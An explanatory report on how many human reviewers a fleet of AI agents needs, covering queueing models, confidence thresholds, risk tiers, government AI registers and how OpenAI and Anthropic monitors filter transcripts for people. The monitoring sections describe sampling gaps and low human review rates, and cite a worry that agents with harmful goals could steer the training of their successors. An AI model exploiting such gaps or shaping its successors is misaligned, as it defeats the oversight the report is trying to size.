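Suppose 2% of the invented fleet's event reviews miss an error that later takes an hour to fix. Fixing these errors adds 20 hours a day to the 50 hours of checking, which raises the offered load from five to seven. The seven posts that seemed like enough would then have no spare capacity. To keep fewer than a third of reviews waiting, the company would need ten posts, or 20 people.

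### How the choice of agent changes the workload

Companies can lower the escalation rate by choosing agents that can detect when they are likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *READY or Not*. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), developed mainly at Scale AI, is a method for finding how much human review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability.

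Researchers gave 16 AI systems the same 750 cases from a clinical audit. In each case, the system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or report that the data were missing or medically ambiguous, and it had to state its confidence as a percentage. A person would review answers below a confidence threshold, and the rest would be accepted without review.

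Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose a threshold for each system, and then tested the threshold on the other half without changing it. This matters because a threshold can fit the cases used to choose it and do worse on new ones. To pass, a system needed more than a good average on the new cases. The lower end of its estimated reliability, after allowing for chance, had to reach the target too. They calculated the reliability of the person and the system together as:

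reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × success of human review

Without any review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. On the second half of the cases, about 84% of the answers it didn't send to a person were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

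Suppose the invented company adds a workflow with 1,000 completed cases a day. GPT-5.4 would send 392 of them to reviewers, and Sonnet 5 would send 296. At three minutes per review, the difference of 96 reviews is 4.8 hours a day, or 1,200 hours a year, which is one reviewer's workload. A clinician who has to reread a patient's record would probably need much longer. At 30 minutes per case, the difference would be ten reviewers. These figures include no buffer for waiting. The percentages can't replace the 0.5% in the fleet calculation, because READY counts completed cases, while the fleet calculation counts single actions, and one case may involve many actions.

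The comparison depends heavily on the reliability target and the confidence threshold. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate on the first half of the cases, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. Yet Qwen needed human review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on only 33.9%. Qwen's stated confidence took only certain values, so the nearest threshold that met the target sent far more cases to review than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values and had to send every case to a person. A buyer would therefore learn more from a curve of review rates at many reliability targets than from the rate at one.

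Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would succeed 90% of the time, rather than having people review the escalated cases. They then repeated the analysis with other values. When they lowered the assumed success rate to 80%, the share of cases that needed review, averaged across all systems and 31 reliability targets, rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. For the pair above, the share rose to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. In the invented workflow, the difference between the two would then be 272 reviews a day instead of 96, which is work for nearly three reviewers at three minutes per review. More cases need review when reviewers are less accurate, because each review adds less reliability. A company that wants to use READY for staffing would first have to measure how often its own reviewers are right.

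Even the 76% target is low for many purposes, since few companies would accept errors in almost a quarter of their payments. With reviewers who succeed 90% of the time, every system in the study had to send more than 90% of cases to a person to reach 85%, and none could exceed 90%. The result also comes from a single type of work, in which a person steps in only after the agent has finished. An agent that asks for help halfway through could need more or less of people's time.

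### Bursts, shared failures and long reviews

Erlang C assumes that escalations arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Any of these assumptions can fail in a fleet of agents. The model also doesn't account for fatigue, which may make reviewers slow down or miss more errors late in a busy shift.

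Predictable peaks are the easiest problem to fix. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 daily reviews arrive in the first four hours because the agents process overnight orders. The morning load is 7.5, which is more than seven reviewers can handle. By the end of the fourth hour, at least 40 reviews would typically be waiting, and a new one would wait about 17 minutes. If the company puts ten people on duty in the morning and five for the remaining six hours, the total is still 70 hours of duty, and about a third of reviews wait in each period. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues recommend recalculating the load through the day in this way. For long reviews, the calculation also has to include reviews already in progress.

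Unpredictable variation is more expensive. If 1,000 escalations a day really arrived independently, the count would fall between about 940 and 1,060 on 19 days out of 20. A company can compare this with its own records, and if the count often reaches 1,300, the buffer is too small. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017), a thesis on staffing large systems, examines how to adapt the square-root rule when demand is more volatile than expected. One general version, which van Leeuwaarden and colleagues give, sets the buffer in proportion to the variation that actually occurs:

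capacity = average demand + β × standard deviation of demand

If the average arrival rate rises and falls by 30% from day to day, then by a rough estimate a load of five needs eight posts instead of seven, and a load of 20 needs 27 instead of 24. The larger team loses more of its advantage because demand rises across the whole fleet at once on a busy day.

Failures that many agents share can cause this. The earlier case of 400 invoice agents that tripled their escalations after an update is an extreme example, but a smaller failure can also occupy reviewers for hours. Suppose a supplier changes its invoice format and 200 agents each escalate one extra case within a few minutes. Seven reviewers can finish 140 reviews an hour, and normal work takes 100 of those, which leaves 40 for the extra cases. The queue therefore takes about five hours to clear. An AI monitor that suddenly flags a harmless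 pattern could cause a similar surge.

A fleet four times as large would have 24 reviewers on duty, who could finish 480 reviews an hour, and 400 would normally arrive each hour. If the same change produced 800 extra cases, the queue would take ten hours to clear, twice as long as in the smaller fleet. The square-root rule saves money by keeping proportionally less slack in large teams, but a company needs that slack when many agents fail together. It may be better to plan for such days separately, for example by training staff from other departments to help or by having the affected agents stop until someone has found the cause.

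The formula also fails when reviews vary greatly in length. Suppose 95% of the invented fleet's event reviews take one minute and the other 5% take 41 minutes. The average is still three minutes and the offered load is still five. But by a standard approximation, the average wait with seven reviewers rises from 29 seconds to about 2.3 minutes, because several simultaneous long reviews can occupy most of the team. The square-root rule is more robust. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues cite a proof by Gamarnik and Goldberg that its main properties hold for a wide range of review-time distributions, provided that extremely long reviews are rare enough. *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* cautions that results for one convenient family of distributions do not necessarily apply to others.

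With eight posts instead of seven, the company could separate long reviews from short ones, putting three people on short reviews and five on long ones. Short reviews would then wait a few seconds on average, and long ones about five minutes. But someone has to recognise a long review when it arrives, and an escalation that looks like a one-minute approval may turn out to involve a disputed contract.

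## Concentrating reviewers on the few high-risk systems

The invented company spends 12,000 hours a year on agent reviews. Spread evenly over 1,000 agents, that would be 12 hours each, the same for an agent that pays suppliers as for one that drafts meeting notes. Reviewing every agent as thoroughly as a payment agent, at 160 hours a year each, would take 160,000 hours, or about 133 reviewers. A payment agent might lose $500,000 overnight, but a notes agent is unlikely to do more than embarrass someone, so most of those hours would prevent very little harm.

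In *What affordable oversight looks like*, Donaldson, who writes for the New Zealand consultancy Boost, argues that government agencies should concentrate review on their high-risk systems. He writes that an agency that checks every decision with the same intensity "pays the highest price on offer". In his view, an agency can't make supervision cheap by declaring an agent trustworthy, but it can choose where reviewers spend their time. He concedes that no government has published what continuous supervision of agents costs, so the case for a saving still rests on reasoning about design rather than cost data.

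Low-risk agents still need some review. Reviewers may discover in their first two hours on a notes agent that it can read the whole company's calendars, but they will probably find little in their 160th hour on a payment agent. The company should therefore move hours to the payment agents only while an extra hour there would prevent more harm than an extra hour elsewhere.

### How companies set the tiers

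Companies usually sort agents by how much they do alone (their autonomy), what they have permission to do, whether anyone can undo their actions, how many people they affect and what data they handle. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy. Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks.

| Level | What the agent does | Who takes over if it cannot continue | Example |
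|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Only reads or suggests | A person does the task anyway | Drafts an earnings summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Takes single actions, each started by a person | That person | Drafts a client email for a manager to send |
| T2 | Works through several steps, but a person approves every important action | That person | Fills in a loan application and pauses before each change |
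| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain | A person, after a handoff | Closes minor trading alerts and escalates the rest |
| T4 | Acts without approval, within limits that software enforces | The system moves to a safe state and notifies a person | Approves or declines card payments in milliseconds |

Autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. A card-fraud system at T4 may be safer than a T3 agent with broad access to customer accounts. Hsu and colleagues therefore also record where the agent may work, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The same product poses less risk with read-only access in a test environment than with live credentials.

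An agent's tier can also change without anyone rewriting the agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Hsu and colleagues would reconsider an agent's clearance after a model update, a new tool or wider credentials.

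Donaldson prefers to set tiers for types of decision instead of whole agents. An agent that handles income support might renew a payment by itself if nothing has changed, but if a decision would cut off someone's money, it would only prepare the file. This avoids supervising thousands of routine renewals as closely as the riskiest decision the agent could make. The company needs more detailed records, though, because it has to know which type of decision each action belongs to.

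### What each tier receives

The invented fleet's agent reviews already range from one two-hour review a year for a low-risk agent to four 40-hour reviews for a high-risk one. Event reviews need their own rules. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) uses four treatments. The system completes the decision under "auto" and "spot check", and stops under "gate" and "hold".

Seck tested the design on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to authorise treatment. It made no wrong decision without flagging it for human review, while two standard ways of prompting a language model each made five or six unflagged errors. Eleven cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, and Seck designed the system he was testing. But the test does measure how many errors end up among the decisions nobody reviews, which a company needs to know when it sets tiers.

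### How concentrated the hours are

| Tier | Share of agents | Share of review hours | Running share of agents | Running share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 67% | 5% | 67% |
| Medium | 15% | 20% | 20% | 87% |
| Low | 80% | 13% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns give a cumulative-share curve. The company ranks its agents from the most review hours to the fewest, then plots the cumulative share of agents along the bottom against the share of hours they receive. If every agent received the same hours, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. Here it reaches 67% of the hours at 5% of the agents and 87% at 20%, and is almost flat after that. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, summarises the curve in one number. It is zero when every agent receives the same hours and close to one when a single agent receives them all. For the invented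 fleet it is 0.76.

But the company chose the review hours itself, so the curve isn't evidence about risk, and using it to justify those hours would be circular. If the company cut each high-risk review from 40 hours to 20, the top tier's share of the hours would fall from 67% to 50% without any agent becoming safer.

Independent evidence has to come from records of what goes wrong. A company can count incidents, cases in which reviewers overrule an agent, and serious problems that agent reviews uncover. Suppose the invented company had 40 serious incidents last year. If 30 came from the 50 high-risk agents, that tier's share of incidents, 75%, would be slightly larger than its share of the hours. If 20 came from low-risk agents, a tier that gets 13% of the hours would account for half of the incidents, and the company should probably move some hours there.

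These counts can mislead too. Reviewers who spend 8,000 hours on 50 agents will find more problems there because they look harder. Good reviews also prevent incidents, so few incidents in the top tier may mean that the reviews work, and cutting them could be a mistake. It would be fairer to compare tiers by giving the same eight-hour review to 25 randomly chosen agents from each, which would take 600 hours, or half a reviewer's year. With samples this small, only large differences between tiers would be convincing.

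### How many systems governments put in the top tier

Public registers list how governments classify their AI systems. They show how large the top risk tier becomes in practice, though not which tiers incidents occur in.

The US government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the share at 12.3%, down from 16.5% in 2024, when the test was whether a system controlled or significantly influenced the outcome.

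The percentage depends on what agencies count. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lets agencies report common uses, such as meeting transcription and first drafts, as a group. Counting each one separately would lower the high-impact share. The inventory also includes projects that are not yet running. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611 use cases.

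The share of AI uses classed as high-impact varies widely between agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs classed 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, or 59%. Across all other agencies combined, the share was 7%. NASA has one high-impact use among 425, and told FedScoop that this is because most of its systems are still in research (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The health department also reported very few, despite its public health mission.

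These shares would lead to very different staffing in the invented fleet, if the hours per review stayed the same:

| Share of agents in the top tier | Agent-review hours per year | Agent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (as at NASA) | 5,088 | 5 |
| 5% (original assumption) | 12,000 | 10 |
| 12.3% (US government, 2025) | 22,512 | 19 |
| 59% (as at Veterans Affairs) | 94,588 | 79 |

The calculation takes the extra high-risk agents from the medium tier first. A federal "use" is not the same as an agent, and the federal definition concerns rights and safety more than money, so none of these percentages is a target for a company. But where a company sets the threshold for the top tier can affect staffing far more than whether it has six or seven reviewers on duty.

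Concentrating review on a few systems achieves little if those systems don't get reviewed. AI uses labeled high-impact are supposed to get testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe and a way to appeal. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about these safeguards. Missing information doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, and some agencies have since supplied it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs completed the fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses.

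### Canada's four levels

Canadian departments score each automated decision system with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Donaldson counts 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score places the system at one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review at levels 2, 3 and 4. The 2024 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allowed systems at levels 1 and 2 to decide without direct human involvement but required a person to make the final decision at levels 3 and 4.

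Two features of Canada's directive make review harder to avoid than under the US rules. First, a system counts even if it only assists an official who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In the US, agencies can argue that such a system isn't a "principal basis" for the decision. Second, a department can't lower a system's impact level by carrying out the safeguards that level requires. It can change the level only by completing a new assessment with updated information, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

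### Rules for banks and the EU's AI Act

Banks have long ranked their statistical models by importance and checked the important ones more thoroughly. But Hsu and colleagues report that SR 26-2, the model risk guidance US regulators issued in April 2026, does not cover generative or agentic AI. US banks therefore have to devise their own tiers for agents, and some already have large fleets. At BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on an internal platform with its own approval process for releases.

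Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents fall under the Act but are not automatically high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment or the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore normally qualify. An agent that pays suppliers probably would not, although it belongs in the invented company's top tier.

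Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, recognise when they are trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

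Neither article sets a number of reviewers, a ratio or a minimum amount of time. The closest rule, in Article 14, generally requires two people to confirm an identification made by a remote biometric system before anyone acts on it. A company that gave one person 10,000 decisions a day would arguably not provide the "support" that Article 26 requires, but the Act doesn't specify the limit. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the eight listed areas and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has since postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 in the listed areas and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

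It is also unclear whether Article 14 requires oversight of each action or of the system as a whole. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, favours a recorded decision on every consequential action. Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data, where each action looks harmless but the sequence could be data theft. Remy Wehrung replied that somebody should first justify giving the agent all three permissions together. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, compared its proposal to fraud detection at banks, where software scores every transaction and people see only a small fraction. These are forum opinions, and the post also promotes an open-source tool for scoring actions. A company would need reviewer hours both for agent reviews, which would cover Wehrung's question, and for the event reviews that the post's proposal would create.

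### The reward for calling an agent low-risk

Moving ten agents from the low tier to the high tier adds 158 hours of review per agent, or 1,580 hours in total, which is the work of 1.3 reviewers. A manager who wants to launch ten agents quickly, or to stay within a hiring budget, therefore has an incentive to describe them as low-risk. The company would see the saving immediately, but any harm from the lighter review might not become apparent for years.

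Agencies facing the US deadline for high-impact systems had a similar incentive. They had to put the required safeguards in place by April 3, 2026, or stop using the systems. FedScoop found that around that date, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified three systems as not high-impact, and Veterans Affairs moved four others out of deployment. Both changes freed the systems from the requirements. Some of these decisions may have been correct. For instance, the Energy Department reclassified Microsoft's Copilot office assistant.

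The Department of Homeland Security updated its register months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department's border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard information it had entered. The immigration enforcement agency moved a tool that reads licence plates back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the requirements, although it had been in operation since September 2025. But the department also moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact.

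Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had previously flagged as risky, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Another eight uses gained the label. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The change in definition could explain many of the downgrades even if agencies were not trying to avoid work. But a definition that lets officials choose the label requiring less work in doubtful cases will tend to shrink the high-impact category.

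Human review can be a reason to place a system in a lower risk tier. In August 2026, the US government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and the reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that a summary or recommendation can strongly influence a hiring decision without being subject to the required safeguards.

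An agency might skip testing a system because an official checks every result, and later have too few officials to do the checking. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture described human review that way in October. The article doesn't show that the department had lowered any system's risk classification because of human review, but a company that does so should raise it again if the reviewers leave.

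Not knowing an answer can also lower a score. An earlier version of the Canadian questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, had departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they didn't know the answer. A company copying the questionnaire would do better to give unknown answers the highest score, which would give managers a reason to find out.

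Adding a tier could also weaken the incentive to understate an agent's risk. In the invented fleet, a high-risk agent gets ten times as much review as a medium-risk one, so a small disagreement about an agent's risk can change its review time by 144 hours. An extra tier at around 50 hours would make each step smaller. The company could also pay for reviews from a central budget, so that the manager who describes the agent doesn't save money by understating its risk.

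### Harm from many low-risk agents

Even if every agent is in the right tier, low-risk agents can do serious harm together. The invented fleet's 800 low-risk agents take 160,000 actions a day. Suppose an update to a shared model makes 1% of those actions wrong, at an average cost of $20 each. The company loses $32,000 a day. If nobody notices for 20 working days, it loses $640,000, which is more than the payment agent lost in its bad night.

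Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of modest errors adding up, although it was an automated debt system, not a fleet of AI agents. According to Donaldson, the government unlawfully raised around 470,000 debts and had to repay AU$751 million, about AU$1,600 per debt. It paid a further AU$112 million in compensation. Each debt might have looked like a routine decision, and the scheme made it hard for people to get a review.

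Agents built on the same platform can also share a security weakness. Hsu and colleagues warn that if a platform's standard credentials give too much access, every agent has the same fault, and reviews of individual agents may all miss it. They propose assessing the platform separately to confirm that its software prevents any agent from exceeding a stated limit. If the limit fails, every agent that depends on it loses its clearance.

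For the invented company, this would mean putting the shared platform in the top tier even if every agent on it is low-risk. At the usual 160 hours a year, the platform's reviews would take about as much time as those of 80 low-risk agents. But if the platform failed its review, the company could have hundreds of agents without valid clearance on the same day, and would have to restrict them until it fixed the fault.

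### Auditing the tiers

A company can find the most obvious mistakes in its risk ratings with little effort by having software list every low-risk agent that has permission to move money or change customer records. To find less obvious mistakes, a person has to compare what an agent does with how its owner described it. The people who do this should not report to the manager who wanted the agent.

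Suppose ten of the invented fleet's 800 low-risk agents belong in the high tier. Auditors who check 100 agents at random have a 74% chance of including at least one of the ten, and those who check 200 have a 94% chance. At an hour per agent, the larger audit takes 200 hours, or a sixth of a reviewer's year. If the auditors find a misclassified agent, they should check others from the same team or with the same permissions, because a random sample of 200 would typically include only two or three of the ten. If none of the 200 is in the wrong tier, the company can be 95% confident only that no more than about ten of the 800 are.

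Downgrades need closer attention than a random sample gives them, and they are few enough to check individually. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that each one should at least have a written justification.

Random checks of actions can catch the shared failures that tier audits miss. If reviewers check 50 randomly chosen actions a day from the low tier, and the faulty update makes 1% of actions wrong, they have a 39% chance of finding an error on the first day and 92% within five days, assuming they recognise any error they see. At three minutes each, the checks take 2.5 hours a day. The seven event reviewers on duty have a total of about 20 unfilled hours a day, and the checks can wait until they are free. With a sample of this size, reviewers would almost certainly miss an error that occurs in one action out of 100,000, however serious it was.

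Complaints and appeals can help find rare errors, because the people affected point out decisions they believe are wrong. Donaldson suggests making appeals easy and moving a type of decision to a stricter tier when its appeal rate rises. He also points out that sampling doesn't replace an individual's legal right to challenge a decision, so an organisation whose agents make decisions about people must still have staff to handle appeals.

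Together, the tier audit and the daily sample would take 825 hours a year, or about 0.7 of a reviewer's time. That is roughly half of the work that would go unnoticed if ten agents were misclassified.

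## Letting AI monitors review first

The invented company's reviewers check 50 of the 160,000 actions that its low-risk agents take each day. An AI monitor could read all 160,000 and flag the suspicious ones for people to check. Some monitors block an action before it happens. Others work offline, which means they read the record of an agent's work and flag actions only after the agent has taken them.

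### The case for monitors

Supporters of this approach point out that agents' activity grows much faster than any company can hire. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI systems. As these systems write more of the code, human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic sees this as an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process leaves the next slowest part as the limit. Suppose a software change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If an agent writes it in half an hour, the total falls from ten hours to two and a half, and review takes up 80% of it.

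Hiring human reviewers can't keep up with the volume of work that a large fleet of agents produces. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, makes 2.6 million public code changes a week on the software platform GitHub. Checking them all, at an assumed six minutes each, would take 6,500 people working 40 hours a week.

Monitors can also review old records. For 11 months until April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons content were off for the contractors who rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had a Claude model read everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. After Anthropic set aside authorised testing, 62 remained, and it found no evidence of worrying misuse in them, according to *Anthropic's August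 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name. At 30 minutes each, a person could read the 62 in 31 hours. Reading all 133 million exchanges at one a minute would take about 1,100 working years. These filters look for misuse by people, not errors by agents, but the time needed for human review can be calculated the same way for both.

### An argument from cybernetics

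*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that people cannot oversee a large fleet unaided. CASE draws on four fields, including control theory, which it applies to single agents. It bases its argument about reviewers on a related field, cybernetics, the study of how one system regulates another.

The argument rests on the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. A regulator can keep a system within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances it faces. A thermostat that can only turn on the heating, for example, can't keep a room cool in summer. Telukunta and colleagues treat the variety that a person can handle as fixed, while the agents' variety multiplies with every new agent, tool and permission. Machines therefore have to extend what each person can handle:

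human variety × gain ≥ agent variety

The gain comes from software that sorts cases, summarises them and passes on only the exceptions. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, not just on average, and Telukunta and colleagues would block any deployment that fails it. They also warn that automating deployment makes the condition harder to meet, because the number of pairs of agents that might affect each other grows roughly with the square of the fleet's size. Doubling a fleet from 1,000 to 2,000 agents raises the number of pairs from about 500,000 to about two million.

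The inequality doesn't rest on any measurement. Telukunta and colleagues give no values for its three terms, and they concede that the variety of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate in a working system. Their three studies classify 62 published failures, 22 software tools and 35 company deployments rather than estimate the terms. The studies do suggest that oversight is a common weak point, since 69% of the failures involved it in some way. Only eight of the 22 tools fully supported human oversight, and seven of those were for running agents, not monitoring them. A company that buys only monitoring software may therefore get flags without a good way to pass them to people.

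A company could try counting transcripts instead of variety, although 100 identical invoices add a lot of volume and very little variety. Suppose each transcript in the invented fleet covers ten actions, so the fleet produces 20,000 transcripts a day. If reviewers have 50 hours a day and spend 15 minutes on each transcript, they can read 200, so the monitor has to provide a gain of 100. But a filter that discarded 99% of the transcripts at random would provide the same gain. A company can use the inequality to find out that it has too few reviewers, but even if it meets the inequality, they may be reading the wrong transcripts.

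### How much reaches a person at OpenAI and Anthropic

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research and development to agents. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions such as which experiments to run or which models to release. By their account, AI companies have handed over most of the work and are quickly handing over review, while people still make the major decisions. They fear that a company could eventually give control of its research to agents with harmful goals, and that those agents could then influence how the company trains and tests their successors.

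Pistillo and colleagues say OpenAI's March 2026 post, *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*, implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the company's internal coding agent trajectories went to human review. A trajectory is the record of what an agent did during a task. If the agents produced ten million trajectories a week (an invented figure), people would have between 100 and 1,000 to review.

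Anthropic's figures are counts. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one flag in 2,000. The 50 comes from the company's risk report of August 2026. A later Anthropic document, on measuring the pace of AI development, says that the monitors flag roughly one to two transcripts in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues use this rate to estimate the total, which Anthropic doesn't publish:

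transcripts per week = flags per week ÷ share flagged

Dividing 100,000 by 0.002 gives 50 million transcripts a week, and dividing by 0.001 gives 100 million. People would then read between one in a million and one in two million transcripts.

The estimate works only if all the figures describe the same monitors. Pistillo and colleagues say they do, and that these monitors cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. But the company's monitoring changed between the two documents. The risk report covers February to July, and on August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that offline monitoring now covered most other internal uses of its frontier agents. If the 100,000 flags date from after that change, the number that people read may no longer be 50. This problem affects the estimate of 50 to 100 million transcripts less, because that estimate doesn't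 use the figure of 50.

It is also unclear whether the flag rate applies to all transcripts or only to those that a monitor read. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the monitors had been reading very different shares of the company's internal traffic:

| Internal traffic | Share that monitors read |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
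| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

If the rate applies only to what the monitors read, Anthropic's agents may produce far more than 100 million transcripts a week.

The table also qualifies the claim that AI monitors read nearly everything. Like the random checks of low-tier actions, a 0.2% sample can reveal a common fault but would probably miss a single harmful transcript. According to the blog post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at this rate. Coverage has since improved, but neither company claims it is complete. Pistillo and colleagues write that OpenAI reports monitoring in "most" settings where it uses its frontier models.

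### How the filter sets the number of reviewers

Neither company says how long a person spends on a transcript. At an assumed 30 minutes, Anthropic's figures would give these workloads:

| What people read | Transcripts per week | Hours per week | People at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the filters pass now | 50 | 25 | 0.6 |
| One flag in 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 12.5 |
| Every flag | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1,250 |
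| Every transcript, by the lower estimate | 50 million | 25 million | 625,000 |

At the 1,200 productive hours a year assumed for the invented company, reading every flag would take about 2,170 people, not 1,250.

Anthropic could need one reviewer or more than a thousand for the same fleet, depending on how many flags its second filter removes. People read 50 transcripts a week, but that figure doesn't establish how many they should read. A company can also adjust its filter until it passes only as many flags as its current team can review, in which case a small review queue isn't evidence that the agents are safe.

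Setting the threshold well requires knowing how many real problems each setting finds. Suppose 20 of the invented fleet's 20,000 daily transcripts contain a serious problem, and the company can choose between three settings for its monitor:

| Setting | Flags per day | Serious problems flagged, out of 20 | Review hours at 15 minutes each | Reviewers at five hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
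| Middle | 200 | 16 | 50 | 10 |
| Loose | 1,000 | 19 | 250 | 50 |

Reviewers find four more problems at the middle setting than at the strict one, but they spend 40 more hours on review, or ten hours per additional problem. At the loose setting they find another three, at about 67 hours each. That much time might be justified to stop a fraudulent transfer but not to correct a set of meeting notes.

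The company could use the loose setting for its 50 high-risk agents and the strict setting for the rest. If the high-risk agents produce 1,000 of the 20,000 daily transcripts, and each setting flags the same share of transcripts from every tier, the loose setting would flag 50 of those 1,000 and the strict setting would flag 38 of the other 19,000. Reviewers would have 88 flags a day, which is 22 hours of work for about five people. The company would still miss many problems in the lower tiers, so this works only if it has assigned agents to the right tiers.

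OpenAI's rates would be far too low for this fleet. If the company running it sent 0.01% of its transcripts to human reviewers, they would read two a day, and at 0.001% they would read one a week. With 20 serious problems a day, they would miss at least 18. The right rate for another company depends on how often its agents go wrong and how well its monitor finds the cases that matter.

### When flags arrive all at once

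A team that reads 50 transcripts a week can't keep up with a large incident. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of 5,000 flags at once, which would take that team 100 weeks to review. They say reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency, but doubt that working faster would be enough in a severe one.

Their example is too pessimistic if the second filter passes flags at its usual rate of one in 2,000. Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags a week, so another 5,000 would increase the total by only 5%, and the filter would pass two or three of them to people. The 100 weeks apply only if all 5,000 reach the human queue, for instance because the filter correctly recognises them as serious. Even then the estimate is too optimistic, because the usual 50 flags a week would presumably keep arriving, and a team that can read only 50 a week would never clear the backlog.

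As with the surge of invoice cases, only the capacity left over after normal arrivals shortens the queue. At 30 minutes per transcript, with 50 still arriving each week, the 5,000 would take:

| Full-time reviewers | Transcripts read per week | Weeks to clear the surge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 167 |
| 10 | 800 | 6.7 |
| 32 | 2,560 | 2 |

Few companies would employ 32 people for a queue that normally takes 25 hours a week, so most of the 32 would have to come from other teams. If the flags share a cause, reviewers can also group them and read a few from each group, which might reduce 5,000 transcripts to a few hundred. But a different and more serious problem could end up in a group that looks routine.

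If the agents keep running while people work through a surge, they may also add flags to the queue faster than the reviewers can clear them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies report how long review and repair take, and that governments treat a sharp increase in that time as a warning that they may need to intervene. An ordinary company could use the same measure to decide when to pause part of its fleet.

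### From flag to review to fix

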